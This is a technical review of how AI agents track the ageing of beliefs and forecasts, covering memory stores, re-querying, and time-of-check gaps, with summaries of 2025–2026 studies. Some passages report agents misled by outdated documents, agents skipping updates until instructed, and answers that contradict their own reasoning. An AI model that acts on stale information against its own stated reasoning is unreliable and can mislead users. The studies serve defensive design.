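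A model whose training ended in 2022 has no record of a club dismissing its coach in 2025. But its weights can contain information suggesting that a dismissal is likely, such as the kind of post, a long list of short-lived predecessors or a contract about to expire. A probe could turn this information into something like a lifetime estimate. In one experiment consistent with that account, artificially strengthening the signal made the outdated name less likely and, in most of the models tested, made the current holder's name somewhat more likely. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects competition between several possible holders. Removing it changed few answers, and none of 300 in one model, so the models' answers appear to depend little on it.

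The probe's predictions may also depend on the year in the question. A question about 2026 is more likely to concern a changed fact than one about 2015, which partly explains why probes trained on all years scored at least 0.94. Elbadry and colleagues therefore kept only questions about years after each model's cutoff, which produced the lower figures. Even among those years, later ones leave more time for a fact to change, so the year may still influence the results.

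The main defence is a comparison between models with different cutoffs, which were given the same questions about facts that had changed after one model's cutoff but before the other's. The probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons. The wording and the fame of the club were identical, so neither can explain the difference. But each model had its own probe, trained with labels that depended on that model's cutoff. A probe that had only learned which years come after its model's cutoff would produce much the same pattern. Comparing changed and unchanged facts within a single question year would be a stronger test.

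To use the probe, an agent's builder needs access to the model's internals and a set of labelled examples. AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks examples, so a probe can have a high AUROC without giving usable probabilities. All six models tested were small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the result holds for current leading models. ViAdminShift tested current models and found that many still answer with outdated facts by default, but it did not look for an internal signal.

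### When the search result is the stale part

An agent that doubts its memory can look the fact up, but the document it finds may be older than the memory. For *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases of reversed official guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They counted a model as misled if it answered correctly without help and then wrongly after reading one outdated document.

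In a medical test, a small Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers after reading an outdated document with a neutral heading, and a small Qwen model abandoned 37%. Telling the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew raised these figures to 66% and 75%. The higher figures partly reflect obedience to the instruction, but builders do write such instructions, often to make a model prefer fresh search results to its own old knowledge. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading an outdated document.

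Ahmed and colleagues then took 50 reversals and showed models the same old document with two different dates for "today", one before the guidance lapsed and one after. Changing the date alone had little effect. When the prompt also included the date the guidance lapsed, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in at least 47. Smaller models improved less.

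A publication date does not show when advice expired, so a model that doesn't otherwise know about the reversal has no reason to switch completely. It should treat the document as another dated memory and apply the same calculation. If coaches last two years on average, a two-year-old web page naming a club's coach has a 37% chance of still being right, while a reliable memory from six months ago has a 78% chance. If the two name different people, the club most likely changed coach in between, and the agent should prefer the newer name even though it is currently reading the page with the older one.

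Using dates to judge whether a fact is still true works only if the dates are right. Ahmed and colleagues tested a search ranking that favoured recent documents and those marked as replacing earlier ones. With accurate dates, it reduced the share of misled answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. Without dates it helped little, and with wrong dates it could rank the outdated document first.

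## Storing a dated belief or asking again each time

After an agent estimates a probability, it can store the estimate and adjust it later, or discard it and make a new one whenever somebody asks. Storing the estimate takes less work, but it works only if the agent recorded enough to make the adjustment. An agent that reads "Treaty: 30%" in July cannot tell when it made the forecast or which deadline it had in mind.

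### Five ways to record the treaty forecast

On 1 January 2027 the agent could write down its forecast in any of these forms:

| Form | The record | What the agent can work out on 1 July if the treaty is unsigned |
|---|---|---|
| Bare number | Treaty: 30% | Nothing reliable |
| Number with a timestamp | Signed by 31 December 2027: 30%, estimated on 1 January 2027 | 16.3% for December, if it assumes a constant hazard |
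| Number with an expiry date | The same, plus "do not use after 12 March 2027" | That it needs a new estimate |
| Prediction curve | If still unsigned: 30% on 1 January, 23.5% on 1 April, 16.3% on 1 July, 8.5% on 1 October, 0% after 31 December | 16.3% for December, and a figure for any earlier deadline |
| Full distribution | Signed by 31 March 2027: 8.5%; by 30 June: 16.3%; by 30 September: 23.5%; by 31 December: 30%; by 30 June 2028: 38%; by 31 December 2028: 44%; later or never: 56% | A figure for any deadline up to the end of 2028 |

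An agent can tell from a timestamp how old a probability is, but not how to change it. The forecasting site Metaculus shows users each of their predictions with its date, and Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* describes a button that enters the old value again as a new prediction. When a question is about whether something will happen by a fixed date, reaffirming the same probability implies a higher rate, because less time remains. For example, a user who gave an event a 30% chance of happening by the end of the year on 1 January, and reaffirms it on 1 July, is giving it the same chance in half the time. At a constant hazard, that is equivalent to 51% over a full year.

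An expiry date stops the agent from using a stored probability that has become too inaccurate. The 12 March in the table is the day the constant-hazard rule lowers the treaty's probability from 30% to 25%. For facts without a deadline, the agent needs to choose how much doubt it will accept. If football coaches last two years on average, a memory of who coaches a club has less than an 80% chance of being right after 5.4 months.

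Language models can suggest expiry dates, but the wording of the request matters. *STALE* (2026), a test of agents' memories, prompts a model for the latest plausible date on which something a user said still applies. Under the prompt's instructions, the model should compute the date exactly if the user said "for 6 weeks" and choose one far in the future if the user mentioned moving to a new city. The latest plausible date suits a test because the test needs questions that the old statement could still affect. An agent that used this date as an expiry date would keep most facts well after they had probably changed.

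Sometimes the source of a fact can supply the date. Agents often save successful calls to online services so they can repeat them in later tasks. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (2026) points out that the agent decides whether such an entry is valid only once, when saving it. The paper proposes that services attach to each suggestion a hint on whether the agent may keep it and a stamp showing when it stopped being true. A service can do this because its operators know when its interface changes, but nobody can stamp the treaty forecast in the same way.

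### What a curve contains

A prediction curve for one deadline also contains the probabilities for all earlier deadlines. If p is the original probability and c(t) is the curve's value at time t, rearranging the conditional formula gives the survival function:

S(t) = (1 − p) / (1 − c(t))

For the treaty on 1 July, this is 0.70/0.837, or 83.7%. The same step for 1 October gives 76.5%, so if the treaty is unsigned on 1 July, the chance that it is signed by the end of September is 1 − 0.765/0.837, or 8.5%. The curve doesn't cover 2028, but from the full distribution the agent can calculate that a treaty still unsigned on 1 July 2027 has a 33.1% chance of being signed by the end of 2028.

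The conversion can also be used to check a hand-drawn curve. The chance of no signing can only fall with time, so a curve for a by-date question must never rise, and it must reach zero at the deadline. *Scorable Functions*, a post proposing that forecasters submit small programs instead of single numbers, gives the example of a forecaster who starts at 90% in January and wants to descend gradually to 10% by December. A straight-line descent implies a 42% chance that the event happens in January alone, which is more than most people drawing that line would intend. A constant hazard would give 17.5%.

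The post argues for storing the function because a series of daily numbers takes more space and shows readers only the values already submitted, not the forecaster's plans. A function can also take other inputs, such as the current probability of a related event.

An agent that stores a separate probability for each deadline may end up with 25% for a signing by September and 22% for one by December, which cannot both be right. If it calculates every answer from one distribution over possible signing dates, the later deadline always gets at least as high a probability.

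The record should also include a note that these figures apply only while the agent knows the treaty is unsigned. If the agent has just heard no news of a signing, it can take F(t) from the distribution and use the reporting-chance formula instead.

### Leaving the original number alone

The agent should calculate the current value each time it reads the record and leave the stored value unchanged. Suppose that on 1 July it overwrites 30% with 16.3% but forgets to change the date of the estimate. On 1 October it will apply nine months of decline to a number that already includes six of those months, and get 4.4% instead of 8.5%.

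*Springdrift* (2026), a system for running agents over long periods, follows this practice. It stores each fact's original confidence and calculates a reduced value only when the fact is read. Confidence halves with every 30 days of age unless the builder sets another half-life. The developers checked that confidence declines smoothly and halves on schedule, but this does not show that facts go out of date at that rate.

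The result also isn't a probability, because the values for an event and its opposite no longer add up to 100%. After six months, a 30% belief that the governments will sign in 2027 would fall to 0.5%, and the matching 70% belief that they won't would fall to 1.1%. Such a score can help an agent choose which notes to read first, but a single half-life also lowers the scores of permanent facts, as Karhade found.

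### Keeping two times apart

A belief about who holds an office needs two kinds of dates. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (Niksarli and Baheti, 2026) defines valid time as the period when a fact was true in the world, and transaction time as the period when the database held it as its current record. Database designers have long distinguished between the two.

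Suppose the agent recorded on 5 March 2026 that Lind was trade minister as of 3 March. On 1 July 2027 it reads that Moreau took over on 10 May, after the election. A store with both kinds of time would then contain:

| Trade minister | True from | True until | Recorded | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lind | 3 March 2026 | open | 5 March 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
| Lind | 3 March 2026 | 10 May 2027 | 1 July 2027 | open |
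| Moreau | 10 May 2027 | open | 1 July 2027 | open |

The new fact closes the old one without deleting it. To find out who was minister on 1 June 2027, an agent reads the rows that are still current and finds Moreau. Somebody investigating why the agent wrote to Lind on 1 June reads the row that was current that day, which still lists Lind as minister. *Time and Space* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more everyday example. "Was the trip still planned on 27 January?" depends on valid time, while "Did I know about the trip before I paid for it?" depends on when the information arrived. A system with one timestamp per fact would confuse the two questions.

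The extra history can make search less accurate. Niksarli and Baheti tested their store on 60 questions about long conversations, ten of each type. On questions about facts that had changed, an ordinary search over current records and a search restricted to a given date both found the answer 80% of the time. On eight questions that required reasoning about dates, the ordinary search succeeded five times and the dated one three times. They attribute the dated search's worse result to the system collecting 100 similar entries before discarding those from the wrong period, which let old versions take the place of the answer. A difference of two questions out of eight is too small to show that dated search is worse, but filtering by date before ranking by similarity would avoid the problem.

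### Retiring a fact when its replacement arrives

To close an old row, the agent must notice that a new sentence concerns the same fact. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) tests one way to do this in MemStrata, a memory product from Yadav's own company. The program breaks each suitable sentence into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "service", "runs on port" and "8080". If a current row has the same subject and relation but a different value, the program sets that row's end date and links it to the new one. If the value is the same, the program counts the sentence as confirmation. Searches then return only current rows.

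Comparing sentences by similarity of meaning, the usual method in agent memory, cannot distinguish contradictions from restatements. Changing a port number, for example, alters a sentence less than rewording it does. Among 98 labelled pairs of sentences, the average similarity was 0.81 for pairs that contradicted each other and 0.80 for pairs that restated the same fact.

For the main test, Yadav wrote 90 pairs of statements about software that differed only in one value, such as a session timeout of 1,800 seconds and then 3,600. The system was given the older statement, then the newer one, and had to answer a question about the current value. Ordinary retrieval, which finds the stored sentences most similar to the question, was right 20% to 43% of the time across four sets of questions, while MemStrata was right 95% to 100% of the time. Much of that gap came from the language model declining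 to answer when it was given two conflicting values. When it had to answer, ordinary retrieval was right 63% to 85% of the time and gave the replaced value 15% to 40% of the time. MemStrata gave the replaced value at most 3% of the time. On 50 questions about facts that had not changed, MemStrata scored 82% and ordinary retrieval 86%, so retiring old entries reduced accuracy only slightly.

The test favoured MemStrata. Only the order in which the statements arrived showed which value was current, and the ordinary system did not show the model that order. A fairer comparison would have used a system that printed a date beside each statement. The statements also followed neat templates. On messier text, the program broke down only about 44% of sentences correctly, compared with about 97% before, and Yadav set that test aside. All the answers came from one small model with 7 billion parameters.

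*StaleBench* (2026) provides part of the missing comparison. If the timestamps are clean, sorting by them usually puts the current fact first, though not for the facts that change most. But the old fact stays in the context, and the model may still use it. When the model did not see the dates, two systems that returned the same top result for every query differed in answer accuracy by at least 29.5 percentage points. Retiring old facts removes the contradiction, provided that the system recognises when two sentences are about the same fact and that information arrives in order.

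Information often arrives out of order. Suppose the agent learns on 1 July that Moreau has replaced Lind, then opens a 2026 article about Lind on 2 July. A store that treats the latest arrival as the latest fact will again list Lind as the current officeholder. To avoid this, the store needs to compare the dates the sources refer to, which Yadav leaves for later work.

### Changes that nobody has reported

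A two-time store handles changes that the agent has learned about, but it doesn't account for the growing chance that the agent has missed one. From 10 May to 1 July 2027, the row for Lind was the same as it had been the year before, with an open end date. Cheng and colleagues interpret an open end as "still true as far as the system knows", which describes the system's knowledge rather than the world.

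*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tests this gap in an experiment. An agent inherits a one-line memory based on a record from day 31. In one version, a new record replaces the old one on day 68, but nobody rewrites the memory. The line is therefore identical in both versions when the agent has to decide on day 79. The agent can discover the correction only by using one of its limited checks on that memory.

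To cover unobserved changes, the store also needs the last date good evidence confirmed the fact and a rule for how long such facts last. On 1 July 2027, the agent would then read "Lind, open" together with the 32% chance calculated earlier. If the agent sees the same claim again, it should move the confirmation date only to the date the claim refers to.

### Asking again

Alternatively, the agent can re-query by searching for current information and asking the model for a new probability, ignoring any earlier estimate. It then picks up news without anyone having to choose a hazard rate or maintain a store. As language models become better forecasters, there is less reason to prepare answers in advance.

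When asked again, the model still has to work out how much of the year is left and how that affects the probability. If it finds no news and repeats the 30% that was reasonable in January, it makes the same mistake as an agent that relies on an old note.

Two experiments from 2026 compare fresh forecasts with ones that build on earlier work. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) collected 150 questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, all closing within 14 days and priced between 10% and 90%. Every two days they searched for evidence on each question with four commercial services and saved the results, producing 614 snapshots. After the questions closed, they fed the snapshots to language models in order. Every run had the same information, and the researchers could vary what a model carried over from one snapshot to the next.

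The memory tests used one model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its answers were graded by the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| What the model had besides the newest search results | Average Brier score | Average change between forecasts | Changes in the market's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
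| Previous forecast, its reasons and running notes | 0.228 | 4.5 points | 59% |
| Previous forecast and its reasons | 0.232 | 4.9 points | 59% |
| Nothing | 0.237 | 8.4 points | 50% |
| All earlier search results | 0.232 | 5.9 points | 49% |

Without memory, the average change nearly doubled, and the forecast moved in the same direction as the market only half the time, no better than chance. Notes scored about as well as rereading everything, and used 9.5 million input tokens (the word fragments that models read) instead of 19.5 million. A variant in which the model searched the earlier results by keyword scored worse than notes, at 0.241.

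Most of the steadiness seems to come from seeing the previous forecast. Adding notes to that forecast reduced the average change only from 4.9 to 4.5 points, and a model that reread all the evidence without its previous number agreed with the market no more often than one with no memory. Memory improved accuracy only slightly. Removing all of it raised the average Brier score by 0.010 (uncertainty interval 0.002 to 0.018), and the difference on the last forecast before each event could have been due to chance.

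Notes can also preserve an error. Before Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, made its September decision, softer inflation remained prominent in the notes of all four models in the study. Their forecasts of a rate rise drifted down while the market's went up. The bank then raised rates.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness over a longer period. It replays the news from late December 2025 to March 2026, one day at a time. Agents search the articles published so far, forecast the answers to 330 questions, such as who will become Nepal's prime minister, and choose when to revise each forecast. In early runs, two of the models entered forecasts on the first day and then skipped from day to day without revising them, until the researchers added instructions to update.

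Several agents came to treat the explanations and lessons in their own old notes as settled truth, and made overconfident mistakes as a result. In a separate test, every agent started with the weakest agent's forecasts. All of them improved on these, some only slightly, but none scored as well as it would have by making no forecasts, even though the simulation kept reporting their negative scores.

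The strongest agent, GPT-5.5, ranked the right answer first on 24.8% of questions when it updated its answers throughout the simulation. It did so on 31.2% when the researchers asked it each question afresh, one day before the answer became known. This is evidence for re-querying, but the agent could also give each question its full attention in the fresh run, whereas in the simulation it had to divide its effort among hundreds.

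Memory was still useful. Goel and colleagues tested three models without the ability to write notes, and all three did worse. When searches returned weak or old evidence, agents with notes often kept a sensible earlier estimate, while agents without notes reasoned from scratch and jumped to an unsupported answer.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of time alone. In ForecastGym, each later date came with new search results. FutureSim included one version in which the days passed without new articles, and accuracy fell to 17.9%, but it reported only how often the top answer was right, not how the probabilities changed. Most of its questions also ask who or what, rather than whether something will happen by a deadline. The experiments therefore support keeping a record of earlier forecasts, but they don't show that either method correctly handles an approaching deadline.

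### Comparing the errors

The Brier score allows a rough comparison of what can go wrong. If the correct probability is p and the agent reports q, its expected score is worse by (q − p)². Random noise adds its variance. The treaty then gives these costs on 1 July:

| Source of error | Correct probability | Reported probability | Added to the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-querying with random error (standard deviation 6 points) | 16.3% | 16.3% on average | 0.004 |
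| Stored curve assumes a constant hazard, true hazard falls (k = 0.5) | 9.9% | 16.3% | 0.004 |
| Stored curve assumes a constant hazard, true hazard rises (k = 3) | 26.8% | 16.3% | 0.011 |
| Stored curve misses news that makes a signing likely | 60% | 16.3% | 0.191 |

The 6 points and the 60% are assumptions, but missed news would remain the largest error under most reasonable choices. The other errors are about as large as the loss from dropping memory in ForecastGym. A wrong hazard shape can cause a larger error near a scheduled event. On the eve of the November summit in the earlier example, the constant-hazard rule gave 4.0% instead of the correct 25.6%, which adds 0.047 to the expected squared error.

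Noise in repeated forecasts does little harm to the average score but can hide the effect of time. The treaty's probability should fall by only 0.14 percentage points in the first two days of January. In ForecastGym, forecasts made without memory changed by an average of 8.4 points every two days, partly in response to real news. Noise would also make an agent that acts whenever a forecast crosses a threshold keep reversing its decisions. The agent can ask the model several times and average the answers, but four answers cost four times as much as one and only halve the standard deviation. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the answers share.

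Reading the current value from a stored curve takes one line of arithmetic. In ForecastGym, each forecast with notes used about 16,000 input tokens and six search requests, and the searches cost about nine cents at the main search service's prices. Checking the treaty every day for a year at that rate would use nearly six million tokens and $34 of searches. That may be worthwhile for one important forecast, but not for every fact in an agent's memory.

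Stored curves are also easier to audit, because anyone with the January record can recompute the July figure. A re-queried forecast depends on a particular model and on search results that soon change. Tao and colleagues reran their searches after the questions had closed, with filters meant to exclude later pages, but one service's results still almost directly revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions tested. An auditor cannot recreate a July search in September, so an agent that re-queries should save what it read, along with the date and the model's version.

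### Adjusting between checks and asking again on a trigger

The two methods work well together. The agent reads its stored curve for routine questions and re-queries when something suggests the curve may be wrong. Even an occasional check reduces the error from a curve with the wrong shape. If the true hazard rises with k = 3 and the agent obtains the correct 29.6% on 1 April, assuming a constant hazard from then on gives 20.9% on 1 July. The error is 5.9 points, compared with 10.5 without the check.

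A trigger can be a calendar date, such as the May election or the summit. It can also be a news alert that mentions the treaty, a decision that depends on the forecast, or a change in another belief. For example, if the treaty record lists "Lind is trade minister" among its reasons, closing the row for Lind should prompt a new forecast.

The age of the evidence can also be a trigger for asking again. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes a system that saves search results for reuse and estimates the chance that their content has changed. It sorts queries into five classes and gives each a half-life h, so that after time t the chance of a change is 1 − 2^(−t/h). The half-lives are 30 seconds for real-time information, 3 hours, 15 hours and 16 days for the next three classes, and 22 days for topics considered timeless. An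 agent that accepts a 20% chance of a change could reuse a result in the 22-day class for seven days.

Like the lifetimes that Karhade fitted to Wikipedia text, those half-lives are based partly on edits that change no facts. They are also rough at both ends of the range, because the 30 seconds is an assumption and the 22 days was fitted to snapshots no more than seven days apart. How often an agent should check also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which is a separate calculation.

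When the agent re-queries, it has to decide whether to show the model the old forecast. Showing it made forecasts steadier in ForecastGym, but agents in FutureSim stuck to bad forecasts. A reasonable compromise is to get a fresh estimate first, then compare it with the stored curve's value for today. The old forecast's age hardly mattered in ForecastGym, where it was usually two days old, but a model shown January's 30% in July has the wrong starting point.

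If the two figures differ by no more than the usual noise and the search found nothing new, the agent can keep the curve or average the two figures. If the search did find news, the agent should adopt the new estimate and store a new curve, because the old curve was made without that news and averaging would dilute its effect.

Suppose the agent learns about Moreau on 1 July, asks again, and lowers its estimate for the treaty from 16.3% to 10%. It closes the January record and starts a new curve, which gives 5.1% on 1 October if the treaty is still unsigned. In 2028 a user asks why the agent said 17.7% on 15 June. The January record was still current that day, so the user can reproduce the figure and see that it relied on a minister who had left office five weeks earlier. If the agent had listed the election as a trigger, it would have checked in May.

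## Deciding whether to check before acting

Checking in May would have taken the agent a few searches. Whether a check is worth the effort depends on how likely the belief is to be out of date and how much harm the agent could do by acting on it.

### How an old number leads to a bad action

Suppose an agent prepares a company's sales contracts. A clause about the treaty costs €100 to draft and saves €1,000 if the governments sign by 31 December, so it is worth adding while the chance of a signing is above 10%. In January the chance is 30%, and the agent writes "add the treaty clause to every contract" into its plan for the year. The plan doesn't include the probability that justified the clause, so the agent will keep paying for it until the end of December, even if it updates its treaty forecast perfectly.

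Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, found a similar failure in assistants that keep notes on appointments. In one test, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May and the assistant records how to prepare. On 5 June the user returns and asks how to plan the evening. The records don't show whether the check-up took place.

The researchers examined 346 answers from four models that had the current date and showed their reasoning. In 342 of them, the reasoning stated that the appointment date had passed, but 116 of those answers still advised the user as if the appointment was still to come. Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, produced 111 of these failures, while the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none.

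Putting the date in the prompt, instead of leaving the model to read a clock, reduced the error from 71 of 118 matched cases to 28. When software compared the dates and told the model that the appointment date had passed, the error fell from 73 of 123 cases to 0. But 102 of the 189 answers given with that message used words associated with a completed appointment, a count that includes hedged mentions. The software should therefore also tell the model that the outcome is unknown. For the sales contracts, it could put the treaty's current probability and the 10% limit beside the instruction.

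*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) reports related behaviour in a grid world where hazards can spread and gathering information uses resources. Some agents committed to early guesses, gathered too little information and failed to adjust after conditions changed. Others checked more and worked more efficiently, but sometimes completed fewer tasks.

A forecast can also lose its date when one agent passes it to another. Suppose an agent copies its January forecast, "30% chance of a signing by December", into a message on 1 July without saying when it was made. The second agent assumes the forecast was made that day. On 1 October it applies the constant-hazard rule, counts three of the six months as elapsed, and gets 16.3% instead of the correct 8.5%. Because its figure is too high, it adds a clause that is no longer worth its price.

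The documented failures closest to acting on an outdated belief involve outdated goals. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which a lead agent fixes each sub-agent's goal, information and tools when it creates the sub-agent. If conditions change, the sub-agent may pursue an outdated goal until its run ends. Suppose a run lasts at least 50 steps, the problem appears at a random step, and a correction helps only within the next five. If the lead agent waits for the run to end, it has at most a 10% chance of correcting the problem in time.

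Feng and colleagues let sub-agents pause and request new instructions, which raised task success by an average of 9.1% over the strongest competing system. The test did not isolate outdated information, though, and a sub-agent has to notice a problem before it can ask for new instructions.

### A rule for when to check

Let r be the hazard rate at which a fact changes, m the time since the agent last had good evidence for it, c the cost of a check and L the loss from acting on a changed fact. With a constant hazard, the chance that the fact has changed is 1 − e^(−rm). Acting without a check therefore has an expected loss of L × (1 − e^(−rm)), while a check avoids that loss and costs c. The agent should check if

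L × (1 − e^(−rm)) > c

which is the same as

m > −ln(1 − c/L) / r

Suppose the loss from acting on an outdated belief (L) is 20 times the loss from checking it (c). A check is then worthwhile once the chance that the fact has changed since the last check exceeds 5%. The chance reaches 5% after about half a day if the rate of change (r) is 0.1 a day, and after 51 days if r is 0.001 a day. If L is no greater than c, a check is never worthwhile.

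| Loss from acting on a changed fact | Check after, if r = 0.1 a day | Check after, if r = 0.001 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the cost of a check | 6.9 days | 693 days |
| 20 times | 12 hours | 51 days |
| 2,000 times | 7 minutes | 12 hours |

In an ordinary year, a minister in Lind's country has a 15% chance of leaving office, or about 0.00045 a day. If writing to the wrong minister is 20 times as bad as having to check, the agent can act on its evidence from 3 March 2026 without checking until late June 2026. When the hazard isn't constant, the agent can compare the chance of a change directly with c/L, which is 5% here. After the May 2027 election, that chance is well above 5%, even if the evidence dates from just before the election.

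### Assumptions, and acts that cannot be undone

The rule assumes that the original belief was correct. If the agent was only 95% sure of it, the chance of error starts at 5%, and with L = 20 any delay makes a check worthwhile.

It also assumes that a check always reveals a change if there has been one. If a check finds only half of all changes, it prevents only half of the expected loss. The agent should then replace L with L/2, which lengthens the half-day limit to about a day.

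One check can cover several actions. If the agent is about to send ten letters to the same minister, it can count a tenth of the effort of checking toward each letter.

The agent may also have the option of doing nothing. Suppose it remembers a discounted ticket, and buying the ticket is worth 5 if the discount still applies and costs 20 if it does not. Checking first is better than skipping the ticket only while the chance that the discount still applies is above 20%. At r = 0.1 a day, the agent should buy without checking for the first half-day, check first from then until day 16, and skip the ticket after that. Checking remains worthwhile however old the belief is if finding it outdated would reveal something equally useful, such as the name of Lind's successor.

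For an act that the agent can undo, L is the work needed to undo it plus any harm done in the meantime. An irreversible act, such as sending a confidential draft of the treaty to a former minister, has a much larger L because the agent cannot get the draft back. The last row of the table shows that when L is this large, a check from yesterday is too old even for a fact that changes about once in three years.

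Waiting can also be an easy way to check. If the government will publish its list of ministers tomorrow, the agent can hold the draft for a day, as long as the harm from the delay is smaller than the expected harm from sending it now.

### Decisions that change without news

The treaty clause is worth adding only while the probability of a signing is above 10%. If p is the original probability, q the limit and D the original time to the deadline, a constant-hazard curve reaches the limit when the time left is

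D × ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 30%, q = 10% and D = 12 months, the decision changes when 3.5 months remain. That is after about 8.5 months, around 15 September, even if the agent learns only that the treaty is still unsigned. The agent can calculate that date in January and put it in the plan as a review date.

The date depends on the shape of the hazard and on what the agent can observe:

| Assumption | When the probability falls to 10% |
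|---|---|
| Front-loaded hazard (k = 0.5), treaty known to be unsigned | 1 July |
| Constant hazard, treaty known to be unsigned | 15 September |
| Back-loaded hazard (k = 3), treaty known to be unsigned | 21 November |
| Summit on 20 November, as in the earlier example | When the summit ends without a signing |
| Constant hazard, silence with a reporting chance of 0.8 | 30 November |
| Constant hazard, silence with a reporting chance of 0.5 | Never; it is still 17.6% at the end of the year |

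Reviewing the plan a week late costs very little, because at the limit adding the clause and leaving it out have the same expected result. The expected loss from each unnecessary clause then grows to €15 by 1 October and about €71 by 1 December, so never reviewing the plan becomes expensive.

A check has value only if its result could change what the agent does. In early January, the agent would drop the clause only if news cut the probability by at least two thirds. In mid-September, even minor news could change the decision, but it would make little difference to the expected savings. The main reason to search on the review date is that the agent may have missed something larger, such as a final round of talks.

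### The gap between a check and the act

An agent can check a fact, assume that it still holds, and act after it has changed. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem when it happens in a program.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of this problem in language-model agents. It examined 66 banking, travel and office tasks that each required at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, the agent had to read something, such as a calendar, and later act as if what it had read had not changed. The 56 are tasks where an error could occur, whether or not one did.

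Rewriting the users' requests to discourage such plans only reduced the number of exposed plans from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor recognised 14% of the exposed sequences that the agent planned. Merging the check and the act into one tool worked better, cutting the average time between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. The model no longer reads the result of the check before the act, so merging them is safe only if the tool can evaluate that result itself.

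A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only two papers on the gap between checking and acting. In one of them, *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents that operate web browsers. One task was to buy a ticket if the price was at most $600. The page showed $500 when the agent looked and $700 by the time it clicked.

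All ten agents failed when prices or stock levels changed, and when one-time passwords expired. Three could still select the right button after the page's layout changed, because they identified it in the page's code, but this did not help if the price beside it had changed. Some of the others clicked at fixed coordinates, where an advertisement might have appeared.

Jiang and colleagues then gave one agent software that watched the page during planning and checked for changes just before each action. If it found any, it stopped the action and alerted the user. All 14 test cases produced a wrong action without the software, and none did with it in ten runs of each. A prompt warning about page updates made no measurable difference, because the agent still planned from an old view of the page. The test did not penalise needless stops, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless advertisements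 can cause them.

The added check took less than 0.05 seconds per step and cut the gap between observing and acting from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds. If a price changes once a minute on average, the chance that it changes is 15% during the longer gap and 0.2% during the shorter one. If the agent accepts at most a 5% chance of a change, a fresh check is worthwhile after the 10 seconds of planning but not after the 0.13 seconds.

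That calculation treats changes as random. A hostile website can time a price change to follow the agent's check, so an average rate can greatly understate the risk. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers accept an action together with a condition, such as an unchanged price, and carry out the action only if the condition still holds. For irreversible actions, a builder should prefer this method wherever a service offers it, because it leaves no gap between the check and the action.

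The gap can be much longer when an agent relies on something it read earlier in a task. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) tests this with 40 questions whose answers depend on files. The agent reads a file containing an altered fact, and software then immediately restores the correct version. The old text remains in the agent's context, so the agent can avoid the error only by reading the file again.

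### Do agents check when people would?

In ordinary conversation, nobody tells an agent the rate of change or the costs. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models nevertheless look things up when people think they should. Their dataset, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations across 76 scenarios, ranging from airline baggage rules to live stock prices. In each conversation, the agent has already used a tool, and the user then asks a question that the earlier result might still answer.

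Every conversation comes in three versions with different gaps before the last message. The gaps average three minutes, three days and three months for slow-changing subjects, and three seconds, three minutes and three hours for fast-changing ones. At least five people judged whether the agent should answer directly or make a new tool call in each of the 5,592 versions, and they could either choose one option or lean towards it. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which people clearly agreed.

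The description of those labels is contradictory. On the stated scale, 0 means a direct answer and 3 means a tool call, yet the text describes the 1,112 versions with averages below 0.5 as those where people preferred a tool. It is therefore unclear whether people preferred a tool for 1,112 versions and a direct answer for 1,904, or the reverse. If the error is only in the description, it doesn't affect the main results, because the score gives both groups equal weight.

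That score, which can be called balanced agreement, is the average of how often the model called a tool when people wanted one and how often it answered directly when they wanted that. A model that always checks or never checks scores 50%. The best of 18 models scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none reached 65% with a timestamp on every message.

Timestamps made most models call tools more often, both when people wanted a new call and when they did not. Stating the elapsed time, such as "2 minutes passed", improved a few models by at most four points, so subtracting timestamps was not the main difficulty. Models also called tools more in longer conversations, even among conversations with similar elapsed times. This suggests that the models partly used the number of messages as a substitute for elapsed time.

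Reasoning before answering hardly helped the Qwen3 models. Fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts contained a timestamp, and only 9% to 16% contained words about time. The models also sometimes acted against their own reasoning. The version with 1.7 billion parameters called a tool in 25% of cases after deciding to answer directly, which accounted for 61% of its unnecessary calls. In versions with at least 8 billion parameters the figure was about 2%, so this mismatch cannot explain most of their errors.

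A general reminder to "be aware of the time elapsed" had little or no effect. A longer prompt with worked examples of when to check substantially improved OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but most other models gained little.

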